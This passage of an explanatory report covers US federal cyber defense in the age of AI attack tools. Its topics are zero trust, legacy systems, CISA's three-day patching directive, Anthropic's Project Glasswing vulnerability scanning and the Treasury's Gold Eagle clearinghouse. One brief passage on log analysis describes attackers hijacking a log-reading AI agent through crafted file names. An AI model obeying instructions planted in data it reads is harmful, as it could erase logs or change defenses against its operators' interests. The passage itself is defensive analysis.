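Automation also makes the exceptions more dangerous. Suppose an agency requires security keys on 99 percent of its 10,000 accounts, and the other 100 still accept a password alone. An attacker working by hand might find one or two of these and give up, but an AI agent can try them all. Securing the last 1 percent may therefore do more good than it used to, though it is often the hardest part because the exceptions tend to be old systems and unusual users.

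An agency with little money should probably start by reducing exposure and securing logins, since these steps keep many attacks from beginning. Preapproved containment should also come early because it mainly requires managers to decide in advance. Segmentation is slower and more expensive on an old network, but it is the best protection on the list against a flaw that nobody knows about yet. This ordering is based on how the controls work. No agency has published a test of the same attack frameworks against networks with and without each control.

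### Zero trust, and how far agencies have got

In an older style of network security, users prove who they are at the gateway and then face few checks inside. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit dated November 18, describes zero trust as a set of principles under which organizations verify everything that tries to access their systems, from outside or inside. In the benefits agency, the server in front of the database would check who is making each request, from which device, and whether that person may see that record. An agent that controlled the gateway would still have to pass those checks.

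Zero trust combines strong logins, least privilege and segmentation with repeated checks. An agency can't buy it as a product and switch it on, but has to extend it system by system.

GAO examined the zero-trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies and found that five had addressed all the selected guidance as of August 2026. FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) named them as the departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, along with the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. The headline overstates the result, because the auditors assessed plans rather than working defenses. The completeness of an agency's plan doesn't show how well its systems are protected.

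Almost every agency had a plan. GAO judged that 20 agencies had fully developed theirs and that NASA had partly met the requirements. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan but tracked progress across its many component agencies. Agencies did worse at a more practical task, recording how far zero trust had advanced on every high-value asset and high-impact system, the systems whose loss would do the most harm. Thirteen agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all.

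GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17 agencies. It told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to finish identifying the actors in their systems, meaning the people and programs that use them. This gap is serious because an agency can't decide whose requests to refuse until it knows who is making them. GAO also told the Department of Homeland Security to finish documenting its progress against a maturity model written by CISA, which is part of the department. Thirteen of the 17 agencies agreed with their recommendations, and four took no position. Officials said limited staffing and funding were among the reasons they fell short.

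### Old systems and unfinished repairs

The old database in the example is typical of the hardest cases. It is what auditors call legacy IT, an outdated system that an organization still relies on. GAO's 2025 report *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY* notes that agencies typically spend about 80 percent of their IT money on operating and maintaining existing systems. In 2019, GAO named ten critical systems most in need of modernization. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three. They planned to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had set no date for the last.

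GAO then drew up a new list of 11 systems at ten agencies. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known cybersecurity vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported. One system at the Department of Health and Human Services was also on the 2019 list. Only three agencies had documented modernization plans that included best practices, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*.

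The seven systems with known vulnerabilities are the most worrying, since attack frameworks excel at trying known flaws. Some of these flaws have no patch. The Environmental Protection Agency's system, for instance, ran on hardware its makers no longer supported, and the agency could not fix the vulnerabilities without modernizing the system. Until then, the agency can isolate it. An outdated programming language is a less direct danger. Both Treasury systems on the list used COBOL and assembly code, and FedScoop quoted GAO's warning that few people still have the skills to support them. The code may be sound, but if someone discovers a flaw, the department may struggle to find anyone who can fix it.

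Replacing old systems creates its own backlog. GAO identified 16 IT purchases as particularly critical to agencies' missions, including the system that processes federal student aid applications. As of February 2025, agencies had yet to carry out 75 GAO recommendations on technology and security for nine of the 16, according to OrangeSlices AI. That count doesn't measure the level of risk, because one recommendation may concern a missing document and another an unprotected server.

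Britain's National Audit Office reported similar problems in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Independent assessors examined 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in their defenses. Departments were also using at least 228 legacy systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. About one in three government cybersecurity jobs was vacant or held by temporary staff. These figures don't show which country is worse off, because GAO picked out a few of the worst American systems, while the British count covered all the legacy systems that departments had reported. But the cause may be much the same. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

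### Replacing the cryptography

Agencies also depend on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps the contractor's connection to the gateway private and proves that a software update came from its maker. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. To make the same move, a civilian agency has to find every place where it uses the older algorithms, fund the replacements, test them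 and start with its most critical systems. The benefits agency's gateway may need only an update, but its old database may not support the new algorithms at all. Agencies were already behind on this work when the companies made their announcement. GAO audited 24 agencies between February 2024 and September 2025 and found that none had completed the inventory, funding and testing, and that only one had fully completed any part of it, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). One department had more than four million devices on its unclassified systems. In June 2026, OMB told agencies to draw up migration plans by the end of October. Upgrading later won't protect traffic that has already been intercepted, because someone who records encrypted traffic today may be able to read it once the old algorithms fail.

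### Is this just ordinary security advice?

A skeptic could object that almost everything on CISA's list is ordinary security advice under a new name. Security staff were recommending patches, separate networks and strong logins long before ARTEX.

The officials giving the advice largely agree, since CISA considers the tactics and vulnerabilities unchanged. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said in September that the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). He said the FBI keeps finding the same neglected basics in its investigations, even those that involve AI.

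Agencies now have to follow the advice more quickly and more completely. Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, told the same conference that organizations now need to patch continuously rather than once a quarter. The Canadian cases show that containment has to be faster too, because a plan that relies on a meeting the next morning won't stop an intruder who needs three hours. Approving containment actions in advance, as CISA instructs, is not a new idea either, but an agency could once put it off without much risk.

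The evidence that the basics are enough is weaker than the officials' confidence suggests. It rests on their judgment of incidents they have investigated, from a period when attackers mostly used known weaknesses, and CISA has not published which controls the affected agencies lacked. If AI models start supplying attackers with large numbers of unknown flaws, prompt patching will prevent fewer break-ins and agencies will rely more on segmentation and fast containment. Both are already on the list, so the advice would still be useful, but Bilnoski's prediction would look too optimistic.

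A more difficult objection is that agencies have heard all this before and haven't done it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* overview page notes that auditors have classed federal information security as high-risk since 1997, and that agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023. Another list of recommended actions won't add staff or pay to replace a database from the 1980s. Agencies that lack people and money need Congress to provide them, and agencies that have put the work off may need an order, like the one CISA has issued for patching.

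## How do the federal patching deadlines work, and can agencies meet them?

CISA issued its patching order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on June 10, 2026. From December 7, civilian agencies must fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities within three calendar days, but they may leave the least dangerous ones until they next upgrade the affected system. Agencies can probably meet the three-day deadline on most of the machines they know about, because CISA expects it to apply to only about 1 percent of vulnerabilities. The last few machines will be harder to patch, and an intruder can get in through any one of them.

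### Four questions and five outcomes

An agency works out each deadline by answering four yes-or-no questions. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines them. Two of them are whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog and whether the machine is publicly exposed, meaning that untrusted outsiders can reach it over a public network such as the internet.

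A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. Its technical impact is total if the exploit gives an attacker complete control of the vulnerable software or reveals all the information on the system, and partial if it gives only limited control or information.

Each agency has to answer the exposure question itself, because exposure depends on the machine. The other answers depend on the flaw, and CISA commits in *BOD 26-04* (2026) to publishing them. CERT/CC's guide lists all 16 combinations, grouped here by whether the flaw is in the catalog.

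| In KEV catalog? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Technical impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | No | Total | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
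| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |

As a shorthand for the top category, Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a flaw with three or more of the four attributes needs a patch within three days, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Agencies have 14 days to patch a flaw with two attributes, unless it is an unlisted, automatable flaw that gives total control of an internal machine, in which case they have 60 days.

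Whether a flaw is listed in the catalog affects its deadline the most. Agencies never get more than 14 days to patch a listed flaw, whereas an unlisted flaw that gives total control but is neither exposed nor automatable can wait for an upgrade. CISA also requires forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether an intruder has already compromised the machine, for listed flaws that give total control and are exposed, automatable or both. If a listed flaw gives total control but is neither exposed nor automatable, agencies have 14 days to patch it and don't have to perform triage.

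Some early summaries don't match the table. CIQ's *Three days to remediate*, from a company that sells Linux software and support, reserves the three-day deadline for flaws with all four attributes, but four of the five rows with that deadline have only three of them. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) gives two months as the longest deadline, which leaves out the flaws that can wait for an upgrade.

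### How one flaw's deadline changes

Suppose the maker of ParcelDesk, the fictional upload program, publishes its notice and patch on April 10, 2027. The benefits agency runs ParcelDesk on servers that anyone can reach over the internet. An attacker could script the whole break-in, and the exploit gives total control. Nobody has used the flaw yet, so it isn't in the KEV catalog, but it has the other three attributes, so the agency has three days to patch it. Staff find the flaw on April 10 on every server in their inventory and finish patching by April 13.

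On Friday, April 16, they discover the server that was missing from the inventory. The deadline is Monday because it is counted in calendar days, which include weekends. If they take the server off the public internet but leave it running on the internal network, it is no longer exposed, and the deadline moves to 60 days.

Someone uses the flaw against a hospital that same Friday, and CISA adds it to the catalog on Saturday. The internal server now has three attributes again, so the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also do forensic triage. It would face the same requirements if the server were still on the internet, so moving the server after the listing would gain no time. Satter counts removal from the internet as one way to meet the three-day deadline. Under CERT/CC's table, that isn't enough for this flaw if the server keeps running inside the agency. Staff would have to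 patch the server or disconnect it completely.

CISA's suggested triage schedule, described in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, takes the full three days. Within two hours of the listing, staff decide whether the flaw requires triage and set up a way to communicate that doesn't rely on machines an intruder may control. By the end of the first day, they save the contents of memory, install the patch and begin containment. On the second day they look for stolen data, misused accounts and movement to other machines, and on the third they write a report. These steps are recommended, but IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that CISA links to a federal forensics standard and will probably base the requirement partly on it. In the ParcelDesk case, the two-hour step falls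 on a Saturday.

According to CIQ, each deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine and records it on a federal dashboard, whichever comes first. An agency that rarely scans its machines would therefore have later deadlines for unlisted flaws. CISA can find some of these flaws by scanning agencies' internet addresses, but those scans can't detect flaws on internal machines.

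### The directives it replaced

CISA (2026) announced that it had combined and revised two older directives. *BOD 19-02*, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for flaws one step less severe, counted from when CISA's scanners first detected the flaw. A 2015 directive had allowed 30 days for critical flaws.

CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the KEV catalog in 2021 and gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. These deadlines applied to internal machines as well as those on the internet. CISA could shorten them in cases of grave risk.

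It has continued to set very short deadlines while agencies prepare for the new directive. On Tuesday, October 27, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days left to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws could let attackers take over government web servers without a password.

The 2019 directive relied mainly on severity scores, which show how much harm a flaw could do but not whether anyone is using it. The 2021 directive relied mainly on the KEV catalog, which lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Suppose CISA's scanners had found the ParcelDesk flaw on April 10 and it had a critical score. The 2019 directive would have given the agency until April 25 to patch it. The 2021 directive would have given it two weeks from the catalog listing on April 17, or until May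 1. Under the new directive, the agency has to patch the servers it knows about by April 13, three days before the first attack.

### Why CISA rushes some fixes and defers others

Attackers are exploiting some flaws sooner, and agencies have limited staff to fix them. Satter reported that Butera told reporters defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk. In the directive, CISA said more cautiously that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

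In 2021, CISA had already argued for deferring minor flaws. It said attackers had used less than 4 percent of publicly listed flaws, but had used half of those within two days of disclosure. A three-day deadline would therefore often come too late to stop the first attack, but it could still protect agencies that attackers reach later.

The new plan works only if most flaws can wait. AFCEA reported that CISA found about 1 percent of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. AFCEA doesn't say whether CISA counted each flaw once or once for every affected machine. The difference matters for staffing, because one urgent flaw might affect 2,000 laptops.

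Agencies also need answers to the four questions before they can sort flaws. CISA says it publishes its three answers for every CVE. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that only 45.8 percent of CVEs had CISA ratings for automation and impact when the directive came out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own ratings and says it covers 90 percent. If the 45.8 percent includes decades of old CVEs, coverage of recent flaws may be better. Still, in the first days after a notice like ParcelDesk's, an agency may have to judge for itself whether it has three days or 14.

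Agencies might also be able to defer fewer fixes as AI improves. In the table, a flaw can wait for an upgrade only if attackers can't automate its use. If AI agents learn to carry out steps that now need a skilled person, more flaws will become automatable. If every flaw were automatable, none could wait for an upgrade, and even an unlisted flaw on an internal machine would need fixing within 60 days. CISA's 60 percent estimate therefore depends partly on its judgment of what attackers can automate today.

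Deferral also leaves more unpatched minor flaws for intruders to combine, a tactic CISA warned about in 2021. If CISA learns that attackers are exploiting a deferred flaw, it can add the flaw to the catalog and shorten the deadline to 14 days or less, but this doesn't help the first victims.

### Did earlier deadlines speed up patching?

The deadlines probably led agencies to patch faster. In testimony that The Record covered in 2023, CISA official Eric Goldstein said the share of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies. He also said agencies fixed KEVs an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems.

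Better tools or publicity about the attacks could also explain a fall in long-open KEV flaws at federal agencies. SecurityWeek reported that such flaws fell by only 31 percent among local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which CISA's directives don't bind. The larger federal decline suggests that the order made a difference. However, federal agencies had more help from CISA and may have started with more old flaws to clear. CISA was also reporting on its own program.

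*A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), from the security company Bitsight, examined how organizations responded to the catalog. The Record reported that federal civilian agencies were 63 percent more likely than other organizations to fix KEV flaws by CISA's deadline. About 40 percent of the other organizations met it, which would put the agencies at around 65 percent. On that estimate, agencies still missed about a third of their deadlines, which were generally measured in weeks.

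The catalog also seems to have mattered more for serious flaws. Bitsight found that organizations fixed the median critical KEV flaw 2.6 times faster than a comparable unlisted flaw, but that listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. Some of the faster patching would have happened without a deadline, since news of an attack gives anyone a reason to patch. But the findings suggest that organizations already concentrate on the worst flaws, as CISA now asks agencies to do.

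None of this evidence covers a three-day deadline. Agencies may be able to cut the time a fix takes from six weeks to two by holding fewer meetings and tracking the work more closely. Cutting it to three days may require automatic patching, weekend staff and a complete inventory, which are harder to obtain.

### What the 43-day median measures

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, quoted in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, found that organizations took a median of 43 days to fix KEV flaws in 2025. Discussions of the new deadlines often cite this figure, but it doesn't show how quickly federal agencies patch, because Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations of many kinds.

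The median had been 32 days the year before. Organizations also fully fixed only 26 percent of their KEV flaws, down from 38 percent. The median number they had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with patching records, reports a much shorter median time from detection to closure, which held steady at nine days (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The two figures probably measure different things. Verizon counts the time until an organization has fully patched a flaw, while Qualys appears to count each affected machine separately. If an agency patches 95 of its 100 ParcelDesk servers within nine days and the last one on day 43, both figures could be right. Verizon's measure is closer to what security requires, because an intruder can get in through any server that remains unpatched.

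Qualys also found that the work grew faster than organizations could keep up with. It recorded 527.3 million cases of KEV flaws on individual machines in 2025, up 78 percent from 295.8 million the year before. Four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, 35 percent of cases were still open, compared with 27 percent in 2024. By those figures, organizations closed about 343 million cases within four weeks, up from about 216 million.

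Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached a limit and that organizations should automate it. Qualys sells software for that purpose, but its figures also support CISA's less drastic approach of treating fewer flaws as urgent. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. If that research has since increased the number of patches, the backlog may now be worse.

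Butera said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because agencies should be able to meet that deadline, and he offered help with triage, AFCEA reported. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic." Both views may prove right, depending on the agency. Three days is manageable for a department with automatic patching and ten exposed servers, but much harder for one that runs thousands of machines in field offices and doesn't know where they all are.

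### When a patch fails or doesn't exist

A rushed patch can do as much damage as an attack. If staff install a new version of ParcelDesk over the weekend without proper testing, and it can't communicate with the benefits agency's payment database, people may not receive their money on Monday. Under the catalog rules it published with the 2021 directive, CISA removes a flaw from the catalog if the maker's patch causes a significant unforeseen problem worse than the flaw. CISA restores the listing once the maker corrects the patch.

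That rule helps when a patch causes trouble everywhere, but not when it conflicts with one agency's 1980s database. The agency would then have to isolate ParcelDesk and might have to accept pay slips by mail while it fixes the conflict. If CISA's 1 percent estimate is right, most agencies won't face this problem often. It will come up most at agencies with many old systems, which tend to have the least staff to handle it.

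*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* says the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, and CIQ warns that the clock can start before a patch exists. The risk is smaller for flaws listed in CISA's catalog. CISA's 2021 criteria allow a flaw to be added only when there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. An agency that couldn't apply the remedy in time had to remove the machine from its network, and CISA accepted isolation as a form of removal.

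Unlisted flaws don't have to meet that condition, so the agency may have three days to deal with an exposed, automatable flaw that nobody can patch yet. Taking the machine off the public internet would extend the deadline to 60 days, as it did for the ParcelDesk server, and give the maker time to produce a fix. That is sensible for a test server, but doing it to the main benefits website would shut down the service.

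In its guidance, CISA tells agencies to contact it about special cases. It can help them find temporary protection and set a date for the repair. But it granted no waivers under the 2021 directive, so an agency that missed a deadline for a good reason still counted as late.

Since CISA can't penalize late agencies, it relies on reporting and escalation. Under the 2019 directive, it sent late agencies a list of their overdue flaws and gave them three working days to explain what was delaying them and when they would finish. CISA could then take the matter to senior officials, and it sent monthly reports to OMB. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress.

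Federal agencies' improvement after 2021 suggests that reporting and pressure from above can work without fines. A fine might backfire by taking money from an agency that already struggles to pay for repairs. But pressure won't help an agency that lacks the staff or money to patch faster.

### What changes on December 7

Agencies had until early August to update their patching policies. On December 7, 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, they must start assessing and fixing flaws on the new timelines. They must also identify every machine that outsiders can reach and confirm their list of internet addresses each quarter. These inventories may be as useful as the deadlines, because agencies can't patch servers they don't know about.

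The directive doesn't directly bind contractors unless their contracts require it, but CISA told agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for government use, sets requirements for cloud companies directly. In a June 16 notice, FedRAMP (2026) made its own rules for finding, assessing and fixing vulnerabilities mandatory from December 7. It had planned to do so in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. FedRAMP said the monthly scans that most providers on its older authorization track still used were no longer enough.

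The cloud rules are stricter than the directive because a provider must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the provider has evidence to the contrary. Under the directive's table, that assumption would mean no flaw could wait for a system upgrade. But the rules are also more flexible, since a provider that reduces the danger without a patch, for example by blocking access from the internet, may not need a full repair. Providers must fix KEV flaws on CISA's timelines unless they have a valid technical reason not to.

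A provider that isn't ready on December 7 can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, under a corrective plan that FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules. A cloud company could lose its federal customers over slow patching, while an agency that runs the same software on its own servers would face only reports and calls from CISA.

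The new deadlines have no compliance record yet because they do not bind agencies until December 7. Early figures could be misleading if CISA reports the average time to fix each machine. A count of flaws that agencies removed from every affected machine on time would be more informative.

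## Can agencies use frontier AI for their own defense?

Agencies can use frontier AI to find flaws in their own systems, and CISA reportedly already does. Fixing the flaws is harder. A model that can find the ParcelDesk flaw for an attacker can also find it for ParcelDesk's maker, which has the source code and can change it. If the maker finds the flaw in January and every customer installs the patch by March, an attacker who looks for it in April will be too late. Finding the flaw early doesn't help if nobody acts on the report until May.

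### From a scan to a fix

Suppose ParcelDesk's maker has a model search the program for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's defensive program, describes software that helps a model map the code, start several agents to search it, sort what they find and write reports. In ParcelDesk, one agent follows the file name from the sender's form to the line that saves the file and finds that nothing checks the name. It then uploads a harmless file with a crafted name to a test copy and confirms that the file lands in the folder from which the server runs code. People still have to choose what to scan and set up the test copy, which is needed because testing the live system could interrupt payments.

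Next, a reviewer has to decide whether the finding matters by reproducing it, checking whether an outsider could reach the faulty code and whether anyone has already reported it, and rating its severity. A model can help with all of this, but it may overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings rated by both Anthropic's Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. An agency that relied on the model's ratings would treat nearly every finding as urgent.

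The model can also draft the patch. The obvious fix is to reject any file name that contains a slash, but that would break the system of any state office that uses slashes to sort its uploads by county. The model probably wouldn't know about such an office, though ParcelDesk's programmers might. Once they release a patch, every agency that runs ParcelDesk has to test and install it.

Models can also help staff read logs, for example by connecting a 1 a.m. login on one machine with a large download from another. In a related case, Anthropic says its model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email. On a whole network, the main difficulty is false alarms. If the benefits agency logs a million events a day and ten belong to an intruder, a model that flags one in every thousand harmless events will give an analyst about 1,000 false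 alarms to sort from at most ten real ones.

Logs also contain text that outsiders wrote, including the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could try agent hijacking through a file name. A model that reads logs therefore shouldn't have permission to erase them or change firewall rules.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic had held the model back from the public because of the risk of misuse. By May 22, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions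 earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic was already adding partners to Project Glasswing by June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with a program for vetted security professionals and sorted users into three tiers of access.

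Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The partners mostly searched code they could change themselves, but Anthropic depended on others to fix these projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the early counts of reports and patches, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

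| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog nearly tripled. Maintainers had 1,499 reported flaws left to patch in May and 4,458 in November. They patched 532 in the 164 days between the two counts. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws to them. Patch counts can be too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The counts also don't show how many users have installed the patches, which protect only those who do.

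Garrity is the program's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, against 629 on the company's dashboard. He had noticed a similar gap in September and could not reconcile the figures. He could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those published in 2026, and knew of attacks using only two. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, which is the program's purpose.

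Garrity also questioned how Anthropic's rate of valid findings could rise to 94.2 percent when more than 1,600 findings were duplicates. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone else reported it first or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Duplicates therefore don't lower the rate, but they waste reviewers' time, and the 94.2 percent figure overstates the share of findings worth acting on.

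### Where the work piles up

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check possible bugs before it reports them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or about one in six. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace, and it holds confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Anthropic has got around the delay for some findings by sending them to maintainers without outside review, partly because some maintainers asked for them. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. In October, it also launched a scanning service that open-source projects can opt into. Garrity argues that the service moves the checking to maintainers, citing curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine.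 Curl may not be typical of other projects.

Maintainers were short of time even before that service began. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Organizations fix flaws faster when the code is their own. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to a company's ability to order its own programmers to make a fix. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports an even larger cleanup inside Anthropic, although an "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability. For an agency, this suggests starting with programs its own staff wrote and can change.

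The backlog may soon become more dangerous. Those who find an unpatched flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day wait for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A shorter wait may push slow vendors to patch sooner, but if a volunteer maintainer misses the deadline, agencies could face a public flaw with no patch.

### What civilian agencies have done

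Civilian agencies got access to Mythos slowly. In April, Federal Chief Information Officer Greg Barbaccia told several departments by email that the government wanted safeguards in place before possibly giving agencies a modified version, the Miami Herald reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA didn't have the model that month. The NSA had it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

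CISA got full access to Mythos around June 10, according to Defense One (2026), but the National Cyber Director's office had not yet set clear limits on how to use it. In *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported that technology leaders at other agencies also said they lacked clear direction on how to get the model or apply it to their networks. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were also considering whether CISA should use it to scan other agencies' networks for them. That would spare each agency from learning the tool, but CISA would have to sort everyone's results.

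By July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests federal defenses by simulating attacks, was running Mythos on government code. Paganini (2026) relays this from Reuters in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*. Reuters' sources said the team had already found a large number of flaws but gave no figure, and neither CISA nor Anthropic commented on the record. The report is good evidence that civilian agencies can use a frontier model to find flaws, but it doesn't include how many they have fixed.

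Bronwen Aker of Black Hills Information Security complained to SecurityBrief US that it wasn't clear what code Mythos was scanning. The answer affects who can make the repairs. An agency's programmers can fix code they wrote, but they have to report a flaw in ParcelDesk to its maker, where it waits with everyone else's reports. Flaws in an agency's own programs usually have no CVE number, though, and CISA publishes the ratings behind its new patching deadlines by CVE, so the deadlines may do little to speed up those repairs.

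### Access for states, hospitals, banks and utilities

In Executive Order 14409, Trump told CISA to establish or expand programs that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. CISA's help to states and small operators, such as rural hospitals, banks and utilities, can include access to covered frontier models where appropriate, but the order doesn't entitle a hospital to a model or pay for one. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that such operators could get frontier models through the government, depending on what guidance CISA writes.

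A small hospital may not need a frontier model. It buys nearly all of its software, usually without the source code, so it can't search that code for flaws as Mozilla did with Firefox. It could use a model to look for its own mistakes, such as a forgotten password in a settings file or an administration page open to the internet. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones. The hospital would probably gain more from a vendor that scans its own product and from someone who can install the patches. A community bank that rents its main banking system from a supplier is in much the same position.

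Shared services suit these organizations better than a login to a powerful model. Anthropic has started a $15 million program, separate from Glasswing, that offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments workflow templates, training and hands-on support. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that the program comes as these governments struggle with gaps left by cancelled federal funding. Dividing the $15 million evenly among the 50 states would give each $300,000 and leave nothing for counties and cities.

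### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

Trump's order also gave the Treasury until July 2 to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced its launch under the name Gold Eagle on July 14 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

Suppose two banks, a hospital chain and CISA all scan ParcelDesk with AI and find the same flaw. Without coordination, the maker gets four reports in four formats and has to work out that they describe the same flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to merge the reports, confirm that the flaw is real, judge its urgency and send the maker one report. When the patch is ready, Gold Eagle can tell the organizations that run ParcelDesk to install it. It can also stop participants from scanning the same program twice, which officials call deconfliction.

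The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities and coordinating scanning. It did not say how many reports had come in or how many flaws anyone had patched as a result. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said it was still unclear how much value the program would create. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, urged the Treasury to set a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

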